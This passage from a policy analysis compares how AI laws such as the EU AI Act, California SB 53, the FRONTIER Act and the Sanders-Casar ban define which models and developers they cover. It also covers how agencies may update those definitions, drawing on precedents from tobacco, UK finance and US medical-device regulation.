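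Computation at the time of use causes a different problem, because it changes what a model can do without changing its training. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁶ to write 100,000. The longer attempt is often better, but the training total is the same. A legislature could count this computation too, but the customer often decides how long the model runs, so the developer would not know in advance whether the law applied.

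OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a much smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, though it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. Coding ability matters for cyberattacks, so the bill would have missed the kind of improvement its drafters worried about.

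More models will cross the threshold because computing is getting cheaper. Crowell & Moring reported in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies growth of almost 90 percent a year between those dates. The research group Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Many of the 200 models in 2030 would be well behind the frontier, and an office with a fixed staff would have less time for the few most dangerous ones. An agency could raise the threshold to exclude older models, but it would then miss more of the small, capable ones.

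### Capability triggers

A legislature could avoid proxies by covering models that can do specified dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer or a government institute would test for these capabilities. The definition would then apply equally to distilled and very large models, and it would not need revision every time training methods changed.

Tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than that it lacks one. A developer that wants to stay outside the law can test halfheartedly, or not at all, and an institute that depends on the developer's consent may not be able to check. A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model, because customers can connect the model to better tools or give it longer to work. A law that lists dangerous abilities will also miss any that nobody has thought of.

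Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to a capability trigger is that it gives the regulator information too late. They see frontier regulation largely as a way for the public and government to learn about risks before clearly dangerous abilities appear, but under a capability trigger the law applies only after someone has demonstrated such an ability. This is a good reason to avoid a capability trigger for reporting duties, but a weaker reason to avoid one for the power to stop a release, because the government ought to have some evidence about the particular model before it uses that power.

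Most current laws therefore use computation to decide which developers are covered and dangerous capabilities to decide what those developers must look for. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to develop a weapon or evading human control. If this definition proves unclear in borderline cases, the resulting dispute will be about what a safety plan must contain, not whether a model is legal.

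### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses capabilities to determine which models are legal. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. Their summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

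The bill goes further by banning systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. The first, which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes, is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

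Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this bans AI already in use. It points to the sponsors' press release, where they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. The magazine also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

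The sponsors have a serious argument for a broad definition. If the law covered only superintelligence, the government could not act until someone had built it, which might be too late. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compares the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a pandemic. Casar adds that no other industry gets to set its own limits through voluntary commitments. The sponsors might also reply to Reason that a definition covering today's frontier models works as intended, because they want to halt frontier development.

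That reply conflicts with the rest of the bill. The sponsors say the pause on advanced AI would last only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules and can approve models. But if today's leading models already have a forbidden trait, they would remain illegal after the pause ended, and the department would have no frontier models to approve. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. But a ban on any system with the capacity to deceive humans could apply well beyond frontier laboratories, since even a program that bluffs at poker arguably has that capacity.

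Some people who want stronger regulation also oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a "more measured approach."

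In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This would be much narrower, but it would still need to define the term, which the current bill uses once and never defines. METR's work suggests a drafter could define a rate of acceleration and a way to measure it. But if the limit were a doubling, Anthropic might already have passed it, so the drafter would have to decide whether to stop what developers are doing now or only something more extreme.

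### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company, for example on its annual spending on AI research or computing, instead of on the model. American law often does this in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They argue that a spending trigger avoids the disputes about what counts as training and keeps working if a company achieves its next advance by a different method. It also lets the regulator examine everything the company does. Some risks have little to do with any finished model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or someone stealing the secret of a new training method.

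Revenue and spending are also easier to verify than capabilities, because companies already keep accounts. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company treats it for tax or reporting purposes. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Republican cosponsor Rep. Scott Franklin of Florida says that basing coverage on research investment avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" and protects smaller innovators.

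A company might try to stay under the limits by splitting into smaller companies, so the bill adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates. But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary." Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The omission is presumably a drafting error, since such clauses usually say "directly or indirectly," but a developer could ask a court to apply the words as written.

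The main objection to a developer trigger is that a small company could build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan assume that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and come from five to ten American companies. Distillation weakens that assumption because it lets a company with little money reproduce much of what a rich one has built. Their best answer is that the largest developers will usually reach a new capability first, so regulating them helps the government learn what smaller companies will be able to do later. That supports using a developer trigger for reporting and research, but the trigger would still do little to stop a small company from building something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for other kinds of regulation alongside theirs.

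Revenue is also a worse measure than spending. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything. Under California's law, it would escape the extra duties of large developers until its annual revenue passed $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's revenue limit is far lower, at $50 million over three years. But a laboratory with no customers would still escape these duties however much it spent, because the bill requires a large developer to meet both the revenue limit and a spending limit.

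### Regulating the use

A use trigger applies when someone uses AI for a listed purpose, such as deciding whom to hire. The EU's AI Act has a long list of high-risk uses alongside its rules for general-purpose models. The regulator can inspect the employer or bank that uses the AI, and the law stays the same whatever technology the product uses. A use trigger works well for harms that arise from a particular decision about a person.

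A list of regulated uses works badly for the risks that frontier laws are meant to address. Criminals who use a model to attack a power grid will not register that use, and a model can cause harm inside the developer's own network before it has any outside users. A supplier can also avoid the list by selling a general assistant and letting customers decide how to use it. As AI agents take on many different tasks, it will become harder to tell listed uses from unlisted ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that use-based rules can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, because thousands of businesses have to comply and some will decide not to adopt AI.

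### Combining triggers

The way a statute joins its triggers can matter as much as the numbers. California and the FRONTIER Act join them with "and", so a company has the heavier duties only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold and is also large enough. This keeps small firms out, but a developer can avoid the duties by staying below either limit. Neither text adopts Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, since even the richest developer would be exempt if none of its models passed 10²⁶ operations. The EU joins its triggers with "or", so a model below the compute threshold is still covered if the Commission designates it.

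| Hypothetical developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large company, biggest model 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Full duties | Full duties |
| Start-up, model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $12 billion spent and $40 million earned in three years | Covered | Lighter duties | No large-developer duties |
| Very large company, biggest model 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but with long reasoning | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
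| Small company, distilled model of 9 × 10²³ FLOP | By designation, or if the larger model's output counts | Not covered | Not covered |

An American drafter could fix the problems in the second and third rows by covering any developer that either trains a model above the threshold or spends more than $1 billion on AI over three years. This would cover few companies that work far from the frontier, because few of them spend that much. The fourth row is harder to fix. To cover the small company, the law would need either a distillation clause like New York's original one or an official with the power to designate individual models. If the law relied on designation, the company might not learn that it is regulated until after it has released the model.

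## Letting an agency update the law, and setting limits on that power

Any trigger will go out of date, so the legislature also has to specify in the statute who may change it. It can keep that power or write an update clause, which lets an agency or minister change a definition, list or threshold without a new statute. The choice depends partly on how much the legislature should try to decide in advance.

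### How much to leave open

The case for broad standards is that no one yet knows much about making advanced AI safe. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers meet them, and moving toward rules as knowledge improves.

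The recommendation rests on several stated assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise but can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible, since finding fault with a safety plan is often easier than writing one. But judging a plan also takes staff who understand the technology, so Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that capacity urgently. If a legislature passes a broad standard without paying for the staff, officials will mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them.

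Some historical evidence supports adaptable regulation. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 and had to legislate again in 1852 and 1871. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, uses such cases to argue that rules for new technologies succeed only with technical expertise, centralized oversight and a way to adapt.

The main argument for specific text that only the legislature can change is accountability. The SEC, the CFTC and the CFPB all changed their view of what their statutes covered soon after a new president took office. None of them could have changed a number or a list that Congress had fixed. Specific text also helps a law survive a free speech challenge, according to Mark and Scher. The drawback is that legislatures tend to act late. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation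 Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and they fear that a similar delay with misaligned AI could be fatal.

A third option is to pass no AI statute for now and rely on general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* defends this on the grounds of option value: a government that waits can still regulate later, with better information, whereas a premature rule imposes unrecoverable costs. Its main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which barred the FAA from writing passenger safety rules unless a serious incident occurred. Passengers had to give informed consent, and operators remained liable for damage.

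The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the FAA kept its power to license launches and protect the general public. Congress let passengers accept a risk to themselves, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would not have agreed to any risk. Option value can also favor acting early, since a government that waits until a dangerous model's weights are public can no longer contain them. General laws also do not always fit. The International Center for Law & Economics itself points out that federal brake standards assume a driver who brakes by foot. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018, regulators took 15 months to open the request for public comment, and the company withdrew it in 2020.

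Schuett and colleagues discuss what developers must do, while most of the reversals in financial regulation were about which products the law covered. A legislature could therefore define precisely what a statute covers and leave the safety duties broad. But those precise definitions are also the part of the statute most likely to need updating.

### Recommending changes to the legislature

The weakest kind of update clause lets an agency recommend changes but not make them. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Department of Technology must report by January 1, 2027, and each year after, on "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from industry, academics and others. It must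 also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Any change needs an ordinary bill, which the governor can veto.

SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the bill's compute threshold from 2027. But the bill covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that the agency could not have lowered that figure. The note cites a projection that the cost of a training run at the bill's compute threshold would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The agency could have exempted expensive models by raising the compute threshold, but it could not have extended the law to the growing number of cheaper ones. If a law applies only when two conditions are met, and an agency can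 update only one of them, the agency may be able to narrow the law but not widen it.

### Changing a threshold or an annex

The European Commission can change parts of the AI Act by adopting a delegated act, a binding measure made under a power the EU's legislature has given it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the compute threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art," and must consider developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

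Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. The European Commission has said that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, and that it could add thresholds as well as move the existing one. Under that approach, a model could escape the strictest duties once its rivals had overtaken it, even though it could do as much harm as before. California's yearly review has the same weakness, because the department must recommend definitions that keep up with the most advanced models. A test based on danger would be harder to apply, but it would not release a model from those duties merely because better ones existed.

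The Commission can also update the criteria for designating individual models, under a provision that Hannes Snellman reproduces. It must meet a stricter test to change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission may add a use only if it falls within an area the legislature has already listed, such as employment, and poses at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. It must consider eleven criteria, including how easily people can opt out, whether they can reverse the outcome, and how much good the system does. To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection.

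The same procedure applies to the threshold and the list. The European Commission's *Article 97* page explains that the Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, or extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though acts already in force stay valid. The compute threshold had not changed by July 2026, although more than 30 models had passed it a year earlier.

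### Adding products to a list: e-cigarettes

The US Congress gave FDA a stronger power to update the law in the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, passed after the Supreme Court had rejected the agency's claim to authority over cigarettes. The Act applied immediately to cigarettes, loose tobacco and smokeless tobacco. It also applies to "any other tobacco products that the Secretary by regulation deems to be subject" to it, and the health secretary exercises this power through FDA. To add a product, the agency has to find only that it meets the definition of a tobacco product, not that it is dangerous. The agency must follow the usual notice-and-comment procedure, and Congress has no special veto.

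E-cigarettes were already on sale in 2009. FDA first tried to block imports by treating them as unapproved drugs, but a federal appeals court ruled in December 2010 that the agency had to use the tobacco law unless the seller made medical claims. In April 2011 FDA announced that it would "deem" e-cigarettes to be covered by that law. It proposed a rule in 2014 and finalized it in May 2016, and the rule took effect that August. In the government's annual youth survey, the share of high school students who had recently used e-cigarettes rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2015.

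Deeming brought e-cigarettes under a system that Congress had designed for cigarettes. Any covered product that was not on the market on February 15, 2007 needs FDA's authorization, and nearly all e-cigarettes came later. FDA concluded that it could not change the date, so it had to either ban almost the entire market or hold off enforcing the law while companies applied. It held off, and in 2017 it postponed the application deadline to 2022. Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland held the postponement unlawful. The court set its own deadline, which eventually fell in September 2020, and companies applied for authorization of millions of products.

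Meanwhile a company found a gap in the Act's definition of a tobacco product, which covered only products "made or derived from tobacco." Puff Bar, a disposable brand that had stopped US sales after an FDA warning in 2020, returned in early 2021 claiming that its nicotine came from a laboratory. That year it was the most popular brand among high school students who used e-cigarettes. FDA could apply the Act only to tobacco products, so Congress had to change the definition. In March 2022 it added products containing nicotine "from any source," effective that April. Some companies have since turned to 6-methyl nicotine, a related chemical that they say is not nicotine.

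Courts upheld the update clause. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld FDA's decision to require authorization for e-cigarettes. The next year another court rejected the argument that Congress had given away its legislative power, because Congress had stated the Act's purposes and defined the products FDA could add. But FDA still had to justify each addition, and in January 2025 an appeals court agreed that FDA had acted arbitrarily when it included premium cigars.

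Later disputes concerned individual products. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected an appeals court's finding that FDA had unfairly changed its standards for flavored e-cigarettes after companies had applied to sell them. In June it ruled that retailers, as well as manufacturers, could challenge FDA's refusal to authorize a product in court. By July 2025 FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, but shops were still selling many others illegally.

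The deeming power thus let FDA bring a new product under the law but not adapt the law to it. If an AI statute lets a regulator extend the law to a new type of model, it should also let the regulator phase in or adjust the duties, within stated limits.

### Redrawing the perimeter by order: the United Kingdom

British ministers have an even wider power. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone from carrying on a "regulated activity" without authorization or an exemption, and leaves the Treasury to specify most of those activities by order. An activity generally has to be a business and relate to some kind of investment or property, which excludes very little in finance. The Treasury does not have to find that the activity is harmful. An order that adds a new activity needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament, which can reject it but not amend it.

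The Act also separates the body that sets the perimeter from the one that enforces it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises most financial firms, cannot add activities to its own remit. It publishes reports on gaps in the perimeter, and the Treasury decides whether to close them. An agency that would gain power from an extension must therefore persuade a minister and Parliament. A government could do the same for AI by letting its safety institute propose new capabilities for regulation and leaving the decision to someone else.

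The Treasury used the power to regulate "buy now, pay later" loans. The loans had been exempt because they charged no interest and borrowers repaid them within a year in no more than 12 installments. In February 2021 a review led by Christopher Woolard, a former interim head of the Financial Conduct Authority, called for urgent regulation, and the government agreed. The Treasury consulted in October 2021, published draft legislation in February 2023, and consulted again in October 2024 after a change of government. The order became law in July 2025, and regulation began on July 15, 2026.

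Regulating crypto assets is taking nearly as long. The Treasury consulted on a full set of rules in February 2023. That June, Parliament passed an Act confirming that a crypto asset could count as an investment, so even this broad power needed some clarification by statute. Restrictions on crypto advertising followed in October 2023. The Treasury published a draft of the main legislation in April 2025 and put the final version before Parliament in December. The full regime is due to start on October 25, 2027.

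### A ban that needed a new law

The European Commission has no comparable power over the AI practices that the AI Act bans outright. Only legislation can change that list, as the Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains. The EU treaties let the legislature delegate the power to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and a new ban would be hard to describe as non-essential.

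The list did not explicitly ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The Parliament and the Council added a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify and delay other parts of the Act. They reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The law entered into force on July 27, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports, and the ban applies from December 2, 2026.

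The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids companies to market a system intended to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Its preamble lists content filters and training a model to refuse as examples. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The legislature therefore kept control of what is banned but set a broad standard for the precautions, so they can improve without another amendment.

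The European Commission must assess the banned practices and high-risk uses every year, according to its *Article 112* page, but this review did not prompt the new ban. The Commission published its first report on May 20, 2026, thirteen days after the Parliament and the Council had agreed on the ban. According to the report, most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, but officials had asked them at meetings in May 2025. The evidence was already a year old when the report appeared, which limits the usefulness of a yearly review.

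A comparison of dates also casts doubt on the idea that update clauses make the law faster:

| Change | Made by | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of e-cigarettes | Agency rule | FDA announces its plan, April 2011 | August 2016 | Over 5 years |
| UK regulation of buy now, pay later | Treasury order | Government agrees to regulate, February 2021 | July 2026 | Over 5 years |
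| UK regulation of crypto assets | Treasury legislation | Consultation, February 2023 | October 2027 (planned) | Over 4 years |
| US coverage of synthetic nicotine | Statute | Puff Bar returns, early 2021 | April 2022 | About 14 months |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Amending law | Omnibus proposed, November 2025 | December 2026 | About a year |

The comparison makes legislatures look faster than they are. Both quick statutes made a narrow change as part of a larger bill that already had momentum, while FDA and the Treasury were bringing whole industries under regulation. The table also leaves out bills that stalled, such as the CLARITY Act on crypto assets. Still, FDA and the Treasury had enough legal power during most of those years. An update clause makes a change possible when the legislature is deadlocked, but officials still have to make it a priority and write workable rules.

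### Conditions on the power

A legislature can limit an agency's power to update a law by stating the power's purpose, listing factors to consider, or requiring particular findings. The tobacco law's deeming clause requires only a finding that the product meets the law's definition, while the EU's test for high-risk uses requires more demanding findings. Each requirement makes it harder for an agency to extend its reach casually, but also gives opponents grounds for a challenge. In the United States, a court can set aside a rule because the agency ignored a factor that the statute required it to consider.

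An agency should be able to make the required findings before a disaster. The EU's criteria let the Commission rely on harm that has already happened or on "significant concerns" about likely harm, supported by reports or documented allegations. If an AI statute required proof of actual injury, the regulator could not extend the law to a new capability until that capability had caused an injury.

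The European Parliament's power to block a delegated act is a legislative veto, which the US Constitution does not allow. Congress had put similar vetoes into many statutes before *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House of Representatives had overturned an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country, and the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

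Congress still has lawful alternatives. It can make an agency report a proposed change and wait before putting it into effect, or cancel the change under the Congressional Review Act, as it did with the CFPB's rule on payment apps. It could also require Congress to approve each extension by statute before it takes effect. That would give elected members the final decision, but it would make the update clause useless during a deadlock, when it is needed most.

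Requiring an agency to explain why it has not used its power addresses the opposite danger, that it will do too little. In the EU's first yearly review, one member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The European Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk well enough, but that it would keep watching. Because the Commission gave a reason, outsiders can check it against events.

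A deadline puts more pressure on an agency than a duty to report. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, an EU court held that the Commission had broken the law by missing a deadline for a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Digital Omnibus similarly requires the Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, where product safety laws already give equal protection, so that companies can be spared some duties under the AI Act. But the Commission has no deadline for revising the compute threshold or adding high-risk uses, so it faces a firmer obligation to lighten the Act's duties than to extend them.

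### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause ends a power or rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends one for every future AI regulation, so that rules have to keep up with the technology. In the EU's much weaker version, the Commission's main update powers under the AI Act last five years from August 2024, then renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A deadlock therefore leaves these powers in place, whereas they would expire under an ordinary sunset clause.

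The evidence on sunset clauses comes mostly from case histories, which cannot show what legislatures would have done without a deadline. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within a few years. By 1990 about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and seldom led to the abolition of an important agency. Texas kept its system and has since abolished about 40 agencies and merged roughly 50 more.

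Sunset clauses in US surveillance law had mixed results. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 of its provisions an end date, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, on obtaining business records, was due to expire in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Now that the public knew how officials were using the power, the deadline mattered much more, and it helped opponents force Congress to end bulk collection under the provision. The provision itself lapsed in 2020.

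A sunset clause can also end a program that most legislators want to keep. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants, but one senator's objection prevented a quick vote in the Senate and the program lapsed. Conversely, a temporary provision can last much longer than planned. Congress first set the spaceflight law's ban on passenger safety rules to end in 2012, but has repeatedly postponed the date, most recently to 2028.

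These cases suggest that an expiry date reliably makes legislators revisit a power but doesn't reliably lead them to improve it. Putting the date on an individual listing is safer than putting it on the whole regulator. Under US drug law, for example, the attorney general can temporarily control a new substance for two years, with a possible one-year extension, after finding this necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety." The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1991. An AI regulator with a similar power could cover a new capability quickly, then either justify a lasting rule or let the listing expire. It would not need a vote in Congress to stay in existence while it decided.

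## What happens to a new capability before the regulator decides

Even a regulator that can extend the law quickly needs time to judge whether a new capability is dangerous. Until it decides, a default rule determines whether the developer may use the capability, even if the legislature never thought about the question.

American drug law shows how much the default can matter while a regulator decides. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey doubted the safety data and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a new drug now stays off the market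 until the FDA approves it.

Congress made a similar change for industrial chemicals in 2016. A manufacturer could previously start production after 90 days if EPA took no action. It must now wait for EPA's finding, even if the agency misses its deadline.

### Four default rules

| Default rule | Who bears the cost of delay | Staff the regulator needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed unless stopped | The public, if the product is harmful | Investigators who can find problems after release | The regulator acts after the harm |
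| Allowed after notice | The public, if the product is harmful | Enough people to spot the few filings that matter | Filings pile up unread |
| Allowed after a waiting period | The firm for a fixed time, then the public | Enough experts to finish before the period ends | Reviews are superficial, or officials find ways to restart the clock |
| Forbidden until approved | The firm, and customers who would have benefited | Enough experts to examine every product | Backlogs grow, and some firms give up |

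Most software is allowed unless someone stops it. Exchanges can list event contracts just by notifying the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and the number of listings soon exceeded what the agency could review. The EU's AI Act also lets providers of the largest models release them without waiting for an answer from the European Commission, though they must notify it within two weeks that a model meets the compute threshold.

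A simple calculation helps to compare allowing a product during review with forbidding it. Suppose a review takes *T* days and always reaches the right answer. The product has a probability *p* of being dangerous. A dangerous product does harm worth *H* for each day on sale, and a safe one brings benefits worth *B*. Allowing sales during the review costs *pHT* on average, while forbidding them costs (1 − *p*)*BT*. Forbidding is cheaper if

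*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

The length of the review doesn't affect whether it is better to allow or forbid products while the regulator decides, because a longer review raises the cost of both rules in the same proportion. If a product has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and a safe one provides $10 million of benefit a day, a dangerous product would have to do more than $990 million of harm a day to justify forbidding all such products during review.

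The result is different if the harm is irreversible, as it may be when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. A single loss *L* then replaces *HT*, and forbidding is cheaper if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*BT*.

With the same numbers, *L* must exceed $148.5 billion to justify a 150-day review, but only $14.85 billion to justify a 15-day one. Faster review therefore strengthens the case for requiring approval before an irreversible step. A legislature cannot set policy from the formula alone, because nobody knows *p* for a new frontier model and real reviewers make mistakes. But the formula suggests that a legislature should not apply one default to everything a developer does.

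### How device law treats novelty

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class I devices, such as bandages, must follow general controls, including rules on manufacturing and labeling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as performance tests for that type of device. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

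A company can avoid the full approval process and use a shorter procedure, known as a 510(k), if its medical device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called a predicate. A new type of device has no predicate, so it goes into class III automatically, however low its risk. This used to force makers of fairly safe new devices into the full approval process (Chen, 2026).

In 1997 Congress created another route, called De Novo, through which FDA can move a new device into class I or II. At first, a company could use De Novo only after failing the 510(k) procedure. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 let companies apply directly, according to FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)*.

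The company proposes a class and explains which controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency has 15 days to screen the application for completeness. If it misses that deadline, it must accept the application for review. If it misses the deadline for the final decision, where a mistake could injure patients, the company still cannot sell the device. A missed deadline therefore helps the applicant only at screening, where a mistake does little harm.

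If FDA grants a De Novo request, it publishes a classification for the new type of device along with any special controls. Later devices can then use the first one as a predicate. In 2018 FDA granted a request for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. An AI regulator could similarly use its decision on the first model with a new capability to set public conditions for later ones, so it would not have to start again with each developer.

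The statute gives FDA 120 days to decide a De Novo request. The agency's goal, however, is to decide 70 percent of requests within 150 days, according to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a comparison of FDA's fee agreements with industry by the consultancy Innolitics. The 150 days exclude the time a company takes to answer a formal request for more information, which can be up to 180 days. A decision can therefore take 330 calendar days and still meet the goal. The next agreement, for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, would raise the goal from 70 to 90 percent of requests.

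Novelty also costs more in fees, which FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists for fiscal year 2027:

| Route | Standard fee | Small business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), for a device with a predicate | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo, for a new type of device | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval, for class III | $636,732 | $159,183 |

The first company pays almost seven times the fee paid by a rival that later uses its device as a predicate. It also has to gather the evidence to persuade FDA to create the category. An AI regulator could reduce this disadvantage by refunding part of the first developer's fee when others rely on the decision.

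Under the predicate system, each device may differ only slightly from the last, but the differences add up. In 2010 Johnson & Johnson recalled a metal-on-metal hip implant that FDA had cleared by comparison with older devices, without a clinical trial. If AI developers could skip a full review by showing that a model resembles its predecessor, a regulator could approve a large increase in capability through many small steps.

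### Approving future changes in advance

A device maker normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to its software. This requirement suits AI poorly, because developers often improve a model by retraining it on new data. In December 2022 Congress authorized predetermined change control plans, which let FDA approve specified future changes together with the device.

The company's plan describes the changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. The plan could let the company retrain the software on images from the new scanner and release the update if it finds at least as many fractures as before on a fixed set of test images. If the company wanted the software to find tumors too, it would need a new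 review.

The approach works for devices because each has an intended use, so FDA can tell whether a change stays within it. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable boundary, so a plan for one would have to limit measured capabilities instead. For example, a developer could add languages or reduce errors without seeking approval again, provided the model's scores on tests of biological weapons knowledge and hacking stayed below agreed levels. If a score rose above its level, the developer would have to stop and seek approval for the new version.

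The plan should also cover new tools and longer reasoning time, which can add capabilities without any change to the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, users can change the model themselves, and no one can require them to seek approval. Before publication, the regulator would have to test how dangerous determined users could make the model by modifying it.

### The Amodei proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a mixture of default rules. He rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to slow frontier development. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access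 as employees.

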